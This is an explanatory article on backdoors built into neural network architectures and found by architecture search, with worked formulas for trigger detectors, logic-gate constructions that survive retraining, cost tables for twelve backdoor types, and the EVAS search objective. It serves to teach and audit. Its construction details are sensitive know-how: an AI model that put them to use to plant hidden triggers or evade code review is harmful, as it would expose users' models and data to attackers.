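# Backdoors in neural architectures found by automated search, and how to audit for them

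## Architectures, automated search and backdoors

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of a neural network's structure. An engineer supplies a dataset and a description of the permitted structures, and software searches those structures for one that performs well. NAS is one part of automated machine learning (AutoML), software that carries out the steps from raw data to a deployable model. Microsoft, Google and IBM offer AutoML platforms, as Pang, Xi and colleagues note in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021).

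A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on with a particular change to the input, called a trigger, while the model otherwise behaves normally. In most published attacks, the backdoor is in the network's learned weights, so retraining from scratch on clean data removes it. An architectural backdoor is in the network's structure and can survive such retraining. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) used neural architecture search (NAS) to find exploitable structures.

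### Architecture and weights

The architecture of a network is the set of operations it contains and the way they connect. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fits. Consider a network with a single input x and a single output y:

y = max(0, w·x + b) + x

The weights are w and b. The architecture is everything else: multiplying by w, adding b, replacing negative values with zero, and finally adding the original input x. Training might produce w = 0.7 and b = −0.2, and a second run from another random start might produce different values. Training cannot change the final "+ x", because that step contains no adjustable number, so the output still equals x when w and b are both zero.

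The same network can be written as a computation graph with four nodes, one for each operation, and edges for the data flowing between them. One edge, called a skip connection, runs from the input straight to the last node. Skip connections are standard in image networks such as ResNet, a widely used hand-designed architecture. Practical networks work on grids of numbers. Their main operation is the convolution, which slides a small window of weights across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Other operations have no weights, such as average pooling, which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood.

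### Search space, search strategy and performance estimate

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide NAS into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search may choose from. The search strategy determines which candidate to try next. The performance estimate is an estimate of how good a candidate is, which the strategy uses to guide the search. The simplest way to get this estimate is to train the candidate and measure its accuracy on held-out data.

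A small search space that many researchers use comes from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *NATS-Bench*. Its candidates differ only in their cell, a small graph of operations that the finished network repeats. The cell has four nodes, and each node connects to every later one, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 connections. (In this space the operations sit on the connections, and a node merely sums what arrives.) Each connection carries one of five operations:

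- no connection
- a skip connection
- a 1×1 convolution
- a 3×3 convolution
- 3×3 average pooling

Each of the cell's six connections takes one of five options, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates. Only about 6,500 are distinct, since different assignments can describe the same computation. The cell sits in a fixed skeleton made up of an initial convolution, three stacks of five identical cells with a connecting block between stacks, and a final classifier. A change to one connection therefore appears fifteen times in the finished network.

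Dong and colleagues trained every candidate on three image datasets and published the results, so that other researchers can look up an accuracy instead of computing it. To measure how much the ranking depends on chance, they took the best fifth of the architectures and compared a ranking from one training run per architecture with a ranking from averaged runs. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.77, where 1 means identical order, which implies that between one pair in nine and one pair in seven changed places. Even full training therefore does not reliably show which of two good architectures is better, and a user has little reason to question a candidate that ranks slightly below the top.

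Most search spaces are far larger. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari et al., 2023), a survey that draws on some 1,000 papers, gives the sizes of two popular cell-based spaces as 10¹⁸ and 10³⁵ architectures. Making many decisions by hand narrows the space and makes good architectures easy to find, but a wider space, though slower to search, leaves room for unfamiliar designs.

The search strategy can be random sampling, an evolutionary method or reinforcement learning. An evolutionary method keeps a population of architectures, copies a good one with a small mutation and drops an old or weak one. Reinforcement learning trains a second network to propose candidates and rewards it for accurate ones. The differences in outcome can be modest. Elsken and colleagues report a comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in which random search reached about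 4% error, against about 3.5% for evolution and reinforcement learning. Much of the quality evidently came from the search space, so whoever writes it strongly influences the result.

Estimating how well each candidate performs takes most of the computation in neural architecture search (NAS). The 2017 search by Zoph and Le that made NAS mainstream used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for three to four weeks, according to Elsken and colleagues, because it trained candidates individually. Nearly all later work tries to avoid using this much computation.

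### Differentiable search

The best-known cheaper method is DARTS (Differentiable Architecture Search), which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) introduced in *DARTS*. It starts from a statement of NAS as two nested optimisations. Let α stand for the architecture and w for the weights:

minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimises L_train(w, α)

L_train is the error on the training data, and L_val is the error on held-out validation data. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the best weights for a given architecture. The outer problem compares architectures, each with its own best weights. Solving both problems as written requires a complete training run for every α.

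DARTS reduces this computation in two ways. First, it replaces the choice of one operation per connection with a mixture of all of them. Each operation o on a connection has a score α_o, and the connection outputs the sum of all operations' results, each weighted by exp(α_o) divided by the sum of exp(α) over all candidates. These mixing weights are positive and sum to one. They vary smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust the scores as it adjusts ordinary weights. Second, DARTS alternates between one update of α on the validation data and one update of w on the training data, without solving the inner problem fully each time. When updating α, it approximates the best weights by the current weights after one further training step.

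At the end of the search, the method keeps the operations with the highest mixing weights and drops the rest. Liu and colleagues then discarded all weights from the search, built a larger network from the cells it had found, and trained that network from a random start. Retraining from scratch is the normal last step in this kind of search, rather than a special precaution.

Liu and colleagues report that DARTS took a few GPU days, compared with 2,000 for an earlier search by reinforcement learning and 3,150 for one by evolution. DARTS reached 2.76% error on CIFAR-10, while the evolutionary method's best figure in their comparison was 2.55%. They had no proof that the alternating updates in DARTS converge. The method also has a known bias toward skip connections. When Dong and colleagues ran it on their own search space with CIFAR-10, it quickly settled on cells full of skip connections,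 and those cells performed poorly.

### Supernets and proxy scores

The mixed network inside DARTS is a supernet, a large network that contains every candidate as a sub-network, with weights shared among them. Adding a candidate operation increases the computation needed for training by a fixed amount, while the number of sub-networks grows exponentially. The search judges a candidate by cutting it out of the supernet with the weights it has there and measuring its accuracy. Supernet methods combine the search strategy with the performance estimate, and White and colleagues caution that the three-part division no longer applies to them.

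A supernet is useful only if it ranks candidate architectures in roughly the same order as training each one separately would. White and colleagues list studies for and against the assumption that it does, and conclude that it is hard to predict whether the assumption holds in a particular case. That depends on the search space, the dataset and how the supernet was trained.

A proxy score is any quick measure that ranks architectures without fully training them. Some researchers train each candidate for a few passes over the data. Others compute a quantity from the untrained network, such as an indicator of how fast it would learn at first. These training-free scores are called zero-cost proxies. Research on them continues, and *GreenFactory* (2025) combines several to predict accuracy. A search will favour whatever scores well, and the procedure itself does not require the score to measure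 accuracy.

### How developers use NAS in 2025 and 2026

Much of the earlier literature concerns small image classifiers. In the last two years, NAS has become a tool for making large language models cheaper to run. NVIDIA's Puzzle framework, for example, starts from a trained parent model and searches for a smaller or faster variant. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two models that NVIDIA derived this way from Meta's published Llama 3 models. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies the framework to an OpenAI model.

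In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026) define alternatives for each mixture-of-experts layer of the parent model, score each alternative for quality and resource use, and solve an integer optimisation problem to pick one per layer within limits on memory and speed. Mixture-of-experts layers contain many parallel sub-networks (experts) and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The resulting model has 75.3 billion parameters, down from 120.7 billion. The parent activates 22 experts per piece of text in every such layer, while the new model activates between 4 and 18, depending on the layer. The new model is available on Hugging Face, a public repository.

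The search in the work on OpenAI's model also relies on proxy scores and never evaluates a complete candidate. It replaces one block of the parent at a time, measures how far the parent's internal output shifts, and adds up these scores for the blocks it selects. Bercovich and colleagues note that a simple sum leaves out how pruning one layer changes what later layers receive. To address this, they compress in several rounds, training briefly and computing fresh scores each time.

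The most recent example resembles DARTS more closely. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a small network sets the number and width of the experts in each of 40 layers through a smooth mixture of candidate sizes. Separate error terms reward agreement with the parent model and penalise missing the memory target. The architecture settled during the first 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training, and another 112 billion were used to restore accuracy. Unlike DARTS, this method keeps the weights from the search. Puzzle does too, and its new model inherits most of what the parent learned. These releases show that searched architectures reach the public, but they are not examples of users training a bare architecture from scratch.

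Language models have also begun to propose architectures. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model designs a starting network for a task, marks up to 20 places in it as slots, and proposes up to eight alternative modules for each. An ordinary evolutionary search then tries combinations. The system gave the best result on 11 of 17 tasks, though each result comes from a single run. The starting network alone beat the best published competitor on 10 tasks, so the search often added little. There were exceptions, including one task where the search cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71%. The language model, not a person, writes every alternative in the search space as program code, which must pass an automatic validity check before the search begins.

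*Scaling Closed-Loop Feature Channel Configuration with LLMs* (2026) covers a narrower task, the choice of layer widths. A language model writes the complete code of a network, a training program evaluates it, and the successful programs are used to fine-tune the language model before the next round. Many of the generated programs may fail, and the study strictly records which ones ran and on what data.

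### Who reuses architectures

The usual argument for using someone else's architecture is that searching for one takes so much compute. Pang and colleagues base their attack on this argument. They believe users may prefer a good architecture from a third party, which they may then train on their own clean data, but the paper does not measure whether users do this. DARTS weakened the argument for small image models. It still applies to language models, since the NVIDIA search and recovery training just described took 128 GPUs about 64 hours, or about 340 GPU days.

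The second reason, which does not depend on cost, is that anyone can copy a published architecture, and researchers routinely do. Liu and colleagues took the cell they had found on CIFAR-10 and used it for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, without a new search. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the best cell from reinforcement learning. *LLMForge* (2026), on language models for small devices, rebuilds its comparison models from the published architectures of four existing models, down to the width of each layer and the number of attention heads, and releases the configuration files. Such copying carries over the structure without the weights, which is how an architectural backdoor would have to reach a user who trains from scratch.

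### Triggers, measures and the three places for a backdoor

For an image classifier, the standard description of a trigger is a formula:

x̃ = x⊙(1−m) + p⊙m

Here x is the original image, m is a mask of the same size, p is a pattern, and ⊙ is position-by-position multiplication. The image is unchanged where the mask is 0, the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between blend the two. For a white 3×3 square in the corner of a 32×32 image, m is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the other 1,015. If y is the correct class of x and t is the class the attacker wants, a model f with a backdoor gives f(x) = y and f(x̃) = t with high probability.

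A universal trigger uses one pattern for every input. With input-specific triggers, a second network, called the trigger generator, computes a different trigger for each input. Pang and colleagues chose input-specific triggers, partly because existing defences find universal ones easily.

Backdoors are measured by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and it must stay high for the backdoor to go unnoticed. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. On a test set with ten equally large classes, a trigger with no effect would still score around 10% if images from the target class are counted. A powerful trigger generator may also fool an ordinary network quite often. An attack success rate is therefore informative only when compared with the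 rate for ordinary architectures under the same procedure.

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, distinguish three places where an attacker can put a backdoor. The first is the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some examples, often with a false label, and the network learns the association. Clean data prevents this. The second is the weights, which the attacker edits or fine-tunes before the victim receives the model. Retraining from scratch on clean data removes this kind of backdoor. The third is the architecture, which neither clean data nor retraining changes. An architectural backdoor may be a built-in trigger detector, made of added operations that have no learnable parameters and respond to a chosen trigger. It may also be a weakness, found by search, in an architecture made only of ordinary operations.

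## Trigger detectors built into an architecture

### Definition and parts

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines a backdoor as unauthorised functionality that gives an attacker some control over the model. A backdoor is architectural if it exists in the definition of the architecture. Whenever the attacker's chosen trigger is present, such a backdoor "implicitly or explicitly biases the architecture" towards the attacker's chosen behaviour.

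Neither step requires the backdoor to survive retraining. The word "implicitly" can cover weaknesses that a search finds among ordinary operations, and Langford and colleagues count the architectures that Pang and colleagues found by search as architectural backdoors. Langford and colleagues themselves study the explicit kind, in which someone adds operations on purpose.

A backdoor of the explicit kind has a trigger detector and an aggregation function. The detector takes the input, or some representation of it, and returns a number. The aggregation function combines that number with the network's ordinary computation. Take again the small network y = max(0, w·x + b) + x, and suppose an attacker changes it to

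y = (max(0, w·x + b) + x) · (1 − d(x))

where d(x) is 1 if x equals 7 and 0 otherwise. The detector is d, and the multiplication by 1 − d(x) is the aggregation function. For every other input the network behaves as before. At x = 7 the output is 0, whatever values training finds for w and b.

This detector is perfect by Langford and colleagues' definition because it returns one fixed value for every input with the trigger and another for every input without it. An imperfect detector sometimes returns something in between, which they call a faint detection. Faint detections on clean inputs disturb training and give the network a chance to adapt to the backdoor.

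The attacker in this scenario can edit only the file that defines the architecture. The victim finds the file online, trains the model on private data, checks that its accuracy is as expected, and looks through the file for obvious violations such as an if-statement for one specific input. The victim also runs the model in a sandbox, so the attacker gains nothing by hiding ordinary malicious code in the file. Small deviations from a published architecture do not stand out. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 in a widely used model library differs from the original publication, and that a popular community version differs from both. As an example of a motive, they describe a driver who regularly uses a private road with number-plate cameras and wants the system to misread the plate whenever a certain sticker is next to it.

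### The first construction

Langford and colleagues credit the first architectural backdoor to Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. The 2022 paper mentions two groups that had come close. One added a component to a network definition to verify a digital signature in the input, and the other implanted a payload in an already compiled network.

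Bober-Irizar and colleagues started from AlexNet, an early hand-designed image classifier, adapted to 32×32 images. Its convolutional layers are followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Between the two, a pooling layer averages the data down to a 6×6 grid. The attack replaces this pooling layer with a modified one and connects the input image directly to it. The connection has to start at the image because, after several convolutions with weights the attacker does not know, there is no way to tell whether the trigger was there.

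Their first detector responds to a 3×3 block of white pixels. Pixel values p run from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the modified layer works in four steps:

1. It computes (e^(βp) − δ)^α for every pixel, with β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10. A white pixel gives about 224. A pixel at p = 0.5, halfway between mid-grey and white, gives about 0.013, and a black pixel gives about 0.01.
2. It replaces each result with the smallest one in the surrounding 3×3 region, so a high value remains only where all nine pixels are white.
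3. It keeps the largest value across the three colour channels.
4. It pools the result to the same size as the network's own data and adds the two together.

None of these steps contains a weight. The layer adds almost nothing without the trigger, so the network computes what AlexNet would. When the trigger is present, the layer adds a very large number, and the fully connected layers after it receive values far from any they received during training.

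White patches also occur in ordinary photographs, so this detector can activate by accident. Accidental activations lower the clean accuracy, which makes the backdoor easier to notice. They also allow training to counteract the backdoor. For example, the network can learn a second function equal to the backdoor and subtract it.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore switched to a black-and-white checkerboard of 3×3 pixels. The new detector multiplies two averages over each 3×3 region:

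A = avgpool((e^(βp) − δ)^α) · avgpool((e^(−βp) − δ)^α)

The first factor is large if the region contains white pixels. The second reverses the sign of p, so it is large if the region contains black pixels. The product is large only if the region contains both. Taking the minimum, as in the first detector, would not work here because no region can be both entirely white and entirely black.

### One patch by hand

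With the first detector's constants, a white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10 ≈ 224.4 to the first factor and (e^(−1) − 1)^10 ≈ 0.0102 to the second. A black pixel contributes about 0.0102 to the first factor and 224.4 to the second.

In an all-white patch, every pixel is the same, so the averages are simply 224.4 and 0.0102:

A ≈ 224.4 × 0.0102 ≈ 2.3

A checkerboard with white corners has five white pixels and four black ones:

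- first factor: (5 × 224.4 + 4 × 0.0102) / 9 ≈ 124.6
- second factor: (4 × 224.4 + 5 × 0.0102) / 9 ≈ 99.7
- A ≈ 124.6 × 99.7 ≈ 12,400

The checkerboard scores more than 5,000 times as high as the white patch. (The published formula prints the power α outside the pooling. Read literally, it would give the checkerboard a lower score than plain white, so the calculation here applies the power to each pixel first, as the earlier detector does.)

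However, an average ignores the order of the pixels. Six white pixels next to three black ones, as at a sharp straight edge, give about 11,200, nearly as much as the checkerboard. So the detector responds to pure white and pure black close together in any arrangement. This is less common in photographs than a white patch, but it can occur without an attacker, so the detector is imperfect.

### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

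This backdoor is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as a success. Because it has no target class, Bober-Irizar and colleagues replace the attack success rate with triggered accuracy, the share of triggered test images that the model still classifies correctly. They compare their attack with two that act on the weights. BadNets, the best-known data-poisoning attack, adds triggered examples to the training data, and the "handcrafted" attack edits the weights of a trained network directly. They evaluate the attacks on VGG-11, another standard hand-designed image classifier.

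In the first test the victim uses the attacker's trained model as delivered. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% is what random guessing achieves. The architectural backdoor does as well as BadNets here, at a cost of 1.2 percentage points of clean accuracy. Each figure is the best of 50 trained models, since an attacker who trains the model can pick the best one before handing it over. An attacker who supplies only an architecture has no such choice, so the drop from 80.2% to 10.0% is not evidence about retraining. (Langford and colleagues reprint the same numbers and label the network AlexNet.)

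In the second test, the attacker publishes a classifier for German traffic signs, trained on 19,829 images, and the victim fine-tunes it on 3,158 images of Belgian signs. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass over the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained. Accuracy on triggered images occasionally jumped during fine-tuning because the model assigned them all to one class, and that class sometimes changed.

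Only the third test matters for a user who trains from scratch. The attacker trained on CIFAR-10, and all three backdoors worked before the victim received the models. The victim then reset every weight to a random value and trained the architecture on photographs of 12 celebrities. After this retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than it affected an unattacked model. In the model with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. In the examples shown, that model classified every triggered face as Will Smith.

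Bober-Irizar and colleagues repeated the retraining test on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs, with 50 training runs for each attack, and the architectural backdoor survived on all three datasets. On the faces, a statistical test confirmed that the drop in accuracy differed from that of an unattacked model, though the paper gives the drop as eightfold in one passage and tenfold in another. The backdoored model was also less confident on one clean photograph, at 37% compared with 91% for the unattacked model. A user with a reference model might notice such a difference, but someone training an unfamiliar architecture for the first time would have nothing to compare it with.

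These experiments show that a backdoor in an architecture's structure can survive complete retraining, but only for small images and one hand-designed architecture to which people added the detector manually.

### What the construction requires

Bober-Irizar and colleagues derive three requirements from their results. They revised two of these requirements in the version published under the same title at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023).

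The first requirement is a direct path from the input through the detector to the output. Other parts of the network keep learning, and if the backdoor fires by accident during training, they may learn to compensate for it. The 2022 version requires a path with no learnable parameters. The 2023 version relaxes this because the paper's own construction does not meet it. The detector's signal passes through fully connected layers, which have weights, before it reaches the output. According to the later version, it is enough that the trigger rarely fires by accident. The path must still start at the input image. When the detector read an intermediate layer instead, the attack consistently failed, because convolutional filters end up in different positions from one training run to the next, even on the same data.

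The second requirement is that the detector have no learnable parameters, because retraining would change them and the attacker could no longer predict what the detector responds to. Bober-Irizar and colleagues met this requirement with steep exponential functions, and they suggested that logic gates made of standard operations would allow finer detection. They also tried to find a suitable structure automatically with DARTS, but did not succeed.

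The third requirement, asymmetry, applies only to targeted attacks. An ordinary output layer is symmetric across classes. If the labels "frog" and "car" are swapped in the training data, training produces the same kind of network with those two outputs swapped. A signal that enters before this layer can push the network towards some class, but the class depends on the weights, which the attacker does not know. The class Will Smith, for example, resulted from training by chance. To choose the class in advance, the attacker needs an architecture in which one output differs from the others.

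The 2022 version states that targeted attacks are impossible with its design. The 2023 version adds an experiment that achieves one by feeding the detector's signal to a single output of VGG-11. After being retrained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the network assigned every triggered image to the chosen class, regardless of which class was chosen. Bober-Irizar and colleagues still concentrate on the untargeted design, because the targeted one needs an unusual output layer, which is much easier to see.

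### Arbitrary triggers and a guarantee

Langford and colleagues, who include most of the researchers behind the first construction, list its flaws. It could detect only a checkerboard. It was imperfect, so the network learned to allow for the detector's average leakage on clean images, and training had some chance of disabling it. It slightly lowered clean accuracy, had to be in place before training, and used operations that ONNX, a common file format for computation graphs, did not support. Langford and colleagues also describe it as untargeted, which is true of the main design but not of the variant added in 2023.

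Their alternative takes up the suggestion about logic gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 only if both are 1. Three standard operations are enough to compute it:

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

The sign function returns 1 for positive numbers and 0 for zero. If a and b are both 1, the sum is 0 and so is the result. In the other three cases the sum is 1 or 2, so the result is 1. NAND gates can be combined into any logical function, so an attacker can in principle build a detector for any pattern that such a function can describe. The gates contain no weights, so training cannot change what the detector computes.

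The gate can take other forms. Langford and colleagues ran a random search over combinations of weightless operations and found 1,067 exact NAND gates made of four operations, plus 7,709 approximate ones. The number of gates grows roughly exponentially with the number of operations.

The argument for survival is short enough to follow in full. Let d be a detector that returns the value v whenever the trigger is present, and let ReLU(z) stand for max(0, z). Define a sharpened detector

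d\*(x) = (1 − ReLU(d(x) − v))^α · (1 − ReLU(v − d(x)))^α

and a modified classifier

f\*(x) = f(x) · (1 − d\*(x))

where f is the original network with whatever weights it has. If the trigger is present, d(x) = v, both ReLU terms are 0, d\*(x) is 1, and f\*(x) is 0 for every class. This holds for all weights, so no amount of training can change it. If d(x) differs from v by 0.5, one of the factors becomes 0.5^α, which is below 0.001 for α = 10, and the classifier works almost as usual. For a detector made of logic gates, with v = 1 and outputs of exactly 0 or 1, d\* is the same as d and clean inputs pass through unchanged.

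Training cannot counteract the backdoor indirectly either. When the output is multiplied by zero, the gradient passed to the earlier layers is also zero, so the network learns nothing from an example that contains the trigger. In the first construction, by contrast, each accidental activation produced an error that training could reduce.

The formula limits the guarantee to untargeted attacks in which the backdoor blanks the classifier's output, and to cases where the detector receives the input in the form the attacker expected. Retraining the architecture's weights preserves that form, but changing the architecture, for example by adding a layer in front of it, may not.

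### The measured survival rates

Langford and colleagues built twelve types of backdoor into ResNet18 and trained the networks on CIFAR-10. All twelve reached an attack success rate of 100.0% and lost 0.0 percentage points of clean accuracy. To check that training proceeded normally, they trained networks with and without the backdoor from the same random seed, and the resulting weights were bit-for-bit identical.

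These round numbers follow from the design. A perfect detector never fires on clean training data, so during training the altered network computes exactly what the original would. When the trigger appears, a fixed function takes over. The experiment confirms that the implementation works as the mathematics predicts, and the result carries over to other datasets to the extent that their clean images never contain the trigger. It is weaker evidence for the claim that the trigger can be arbitrary, because all experiments reused the checkerboard for comparability. Support for other patterns comes only from the logic-gate construction.

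Imperfect detectors lowered accuracy only slightly. Langford and colleagues inserted backdoors into a normally trained ResNet18 with 92.96% accuracy, without further training. With an average detector error of 0.001 or 0.01, accuracy stayed between 92.96% and 93.01%. An error of 0.1 lowered it to 90.76% for one of the three types tested and did not lower it for the other two. The test also shows that an attacker can add this kind of backdoor to a finished model without changing its weights.

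In their survey, Childress and colleagues give a different figure for the backdoor of Langford and colleagues. They state that it kept an attack success rate of 96.2% after a full reset of the weights and clean retraining on ImageNet, while a BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. The 2024 paper contains neither number and no ImageNet retraining. A rate of 96.2% would also be odd for a detector that computes a fixed logical function. The paper later appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy as Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), and readers should check that version for the ImageNet figure before using it. The 100% figure for CIFAR-10 is safer to cite.

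### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

The twelve types differ along three dimensions, one of which is how the architecture detects the trigger. An operator-based detector uses only operations such as pooling, activation functions or the selection of particular input values. A constant-based detector also uses fixed numbers stored in the computation graph, such as a copy of the trigger pattern to compare with the input.

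Architectural backdoors also differ in the route the signal takes from the detector to the point where it takes effect. On a separate path, the signal has its own branch and arrives unchanged, as in the construction of Bober-Irizar and colleagues. On a shared path, it travels through the network's own computation, so it must leave the data intact when there is no trigger. A targeted attack on a shared path is laborious because the signal that reaches the later layers must resemble data from the target class. An interleaved path runs partly through the network and partly around it, with several detectors in different places that only work in combination. Langford and colleagues consider this route difficult to build and potentially very difficult to detect.

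The remaining dimension is the goal, which is either a specific class or any wrong answer. Two kinds of detector, three routes and two goals make twelve combinations. Their costs differ widely:

| Route and goal | Added running time (operator-based / constant-based) | Added lines of code (operator-based / constant-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | 6.0% / 4.6% | 7 / 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | 5.4% / 4.3% | 6 / 9 |
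| Shared, targeted | 11,380% / 4.5% | over 100 / over 100 |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% / 4.4% | 6 / 8 |
| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7% / 6.2% | 20 / 16 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0% / 6.4% | 22 / 15 |

One of the twelve types of trigger detector makes the network more than a hundred times slower, which any user would notice. The other eleven slow it by 3.5% to 8%. Ten of the twelve need at most 22 lines in a network definition that may have hundreds or thousands. In a small user study by Langford and colleagues, participants usually missed such additions.

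All twelve types depend on what Langford and colleagues call a semantically meaningful representation, a point in the network where the attacker can interpret the data without knowing the weights. The input image is one such point. The output of a pretrained network is another, if the victim places that network, with its weights frozen, in front of the classifier. So is the classifier's own output, since each number belongs to a known class. Langford and colleagues built a version of GoogLeNet, another standard image classifier, whose detector reads only these final values and fires when an image shares features with three particular classes. This backdoor has no extra connection from the input. The first requirement of Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore describes only their own design, and a reviewer who looks only for a branch starting at the input would miss this backdoor.

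Attackers can also have goals other than causing a wrong classification. Langford and colleagues mention architectures that refuse to train or deny service. Servers often process several users' requests together as one batch, and *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that exploit this. According to Childress and colleagues, these backdoors can overwrite, leak, or subtly bias another user's output, although the attacker has no direct access to that user's data.

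## Searching for an architecture that is easy to exploit

People designed the trigger detectors described so far and added them to existing networks. A search might instead find an exploitable architecture made only of ordinary operations, with no added part for a reviewer to notice. Two research groups tried this in 2022. One looked for an architecture that responds to a fixed trigger and did not find a usable one. The other used a second network to compute a separate trigger for each input, and found a cell that was easier to attack than three other architectures.

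### A backdoor term in DARTS

The first attempt came from Bober-Irizar and colleagues, who changed the objective that DARTS uses to adjust the architecture. Alongside L_val, the usual error on validation images, they computed L_trig, the error on the same images with the trigger added to every one, and rewarded the search for a gap between the two:

backdoor loss = L_val − L_trig

This loss is zero when the trigger has no effect and negative when the network does worse on triggered images, so lowering it pushes the architecture towards sensitivity to the trigger. (The published formula has the two terms in the opposite order, but that contradicts the description next to it, which we follow here.) The weights still learned only the ordinary task. In an earlier attempt, Bober-Irizar and colleagues maximised L_trig alone, and the resulting networks had a high error with or without the trigger.

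They ran the search on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The backdoor loss turned negative but reached only about −0.03 over about 2,500 iterations. The error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A difference of 0.03 means the trigger multiplies this probability by e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.97 on average, for example lowering it from 0.90 to 0.87. Such a small change rarely affects which class the network predicts, and accuracy on triggered digits did not fall significantly.

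When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned the architectures they had found, the networks lost even this small backdoor effect within a few epochs (passes over the training data). The only backdoors that survived responded to values outside the range of real images, such as negative pixel values when all valid values are positive.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues blame the search space, because they think a backdoor needs more complex connections and interactions than DARTS can assemble. Their hand-built checkerboard detector supports this explanation, since it uses exponentials and products, while DARTS chooses among convolutions, pooling and skip connections and adds up the results. They did not test the explanation by repeating the search in a richer space. The 2022 version of the paper adds that small triggers are more prone to accidental activation. Bober-Irizar and colleagues still expect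 that NAS could make architectural backdoors more practical, for example in randomly wired networks, whose connections are generated at random.

### What the attacker controls in EVAS

The second attempt is *The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2023), which presents a method called EVAS, short for "exploitable and vulnerable arch search". The paper is the conference version of *Neural Architectural Backdoors* and has the same main results, with some additional measurements.

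The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the search and publishes the architecture it finds.
2. The victim trains this architecture from scratch on clean data. The victim may also filter the data or inspect the trained model.
3. The attacker submits images with triggers to the victim's finished model.

The attacker has no access to the victim's data or weights, and the victim may expose only the model's answers. The attacker therefore has to prepare the triggers on a separately trained private copy of the architecture and rely on them also working on the victim's copy. The experiments below count as evidence for the attack only if they test triggers on a different trained copy from the one used to prepare them.

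### Why each input gets its own trigger

Pang and colleagues use input-specific triggers partly because defences easily find universal ones. They also argue that an architecture can respond to a universal trigger only if someone designs a detector for it, and that such a detector needs poisoned training data to activate it, which would not fit their threat model. The claim about poisoned data is a misreading of the work by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, whose checkerboard detector worked after retraining on clean data. The argument that someone must design the detector is still reasonable, given the failed DARTS search.

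The other reason is that the trigger generator can learn to make whatever changes the trained classifier responds to. The architecture therefore doesn't need a part that recognises a pattern chosen in advance, as it would for a fixed trigger.

EVAS uses two generator networks of the same design. For each image, one produces the mask, with a single value per pixel, and the other produces the pattern, with three colour values per pixel. EVAS then blends the pattern into the image using the formula given earlier. The attacker trains both generators against a classifier already trained on clean images.

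### The attack objective

Let f(x; α, w) be a classifier with architecture α and weights w, and let g(x; φ) be image x after a generator with weights φ has added its trigger. As before, w\*(α) stands for the weights that ordinary training produces for architecture α. The attack objective is

L_atk(α, φ) = E[ ℓ(f(x; α, w\*(α)), y) + λ · ℓ(f(g(x; φ); α, w\*(α)), t) ]

Here E is the average over images x with correct class y, ℓ is the classification error, t is the attacker's target class, and λ sets the relative importance of the two terms. The first term is small if the classifier labels clean images correctly, and the second is small if the classifier assigns triggered images to the target class.

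Suppose that ℓ is cross-entropy and λ is 1. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on clean images, the first term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If the best available generator raises the probability of the target class to 0.5, the second term is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the total is 0.80. With an equally accurate architecture that is easier to exploit, the generator might raise this probability to 0.9, which would lower the total to 0.21.

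Pang and colleagues call an architecture exploitable if some generator brings L_atk below a threshold. They do not state the threshold, so the definition alone can rank architectures but not identify which are exploitable. The objective also does not limit how much of an image the generator may change. It treats w\*(α) as a single set of weights, although every training run produces a different set and a generator that works on one may fail on another.

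Minimising L_atk directly would take more computation than an ordinary architecture search, because the attacker would have to train each candidate classifier and then train a generator against it before measuring the result. Pang and colleagues avoid this with a proxy score that requires no training. The score is based on the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 to describe how networks learn.

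### The neural tangent kernel

For a network with two outputs and two parameters, the Jacobian J at a given input is a 2×2 table. Each row corresponds to an output and each column to a parameter. Each entry is the rate at which its row's output changes when its column's parameter changes slightly.

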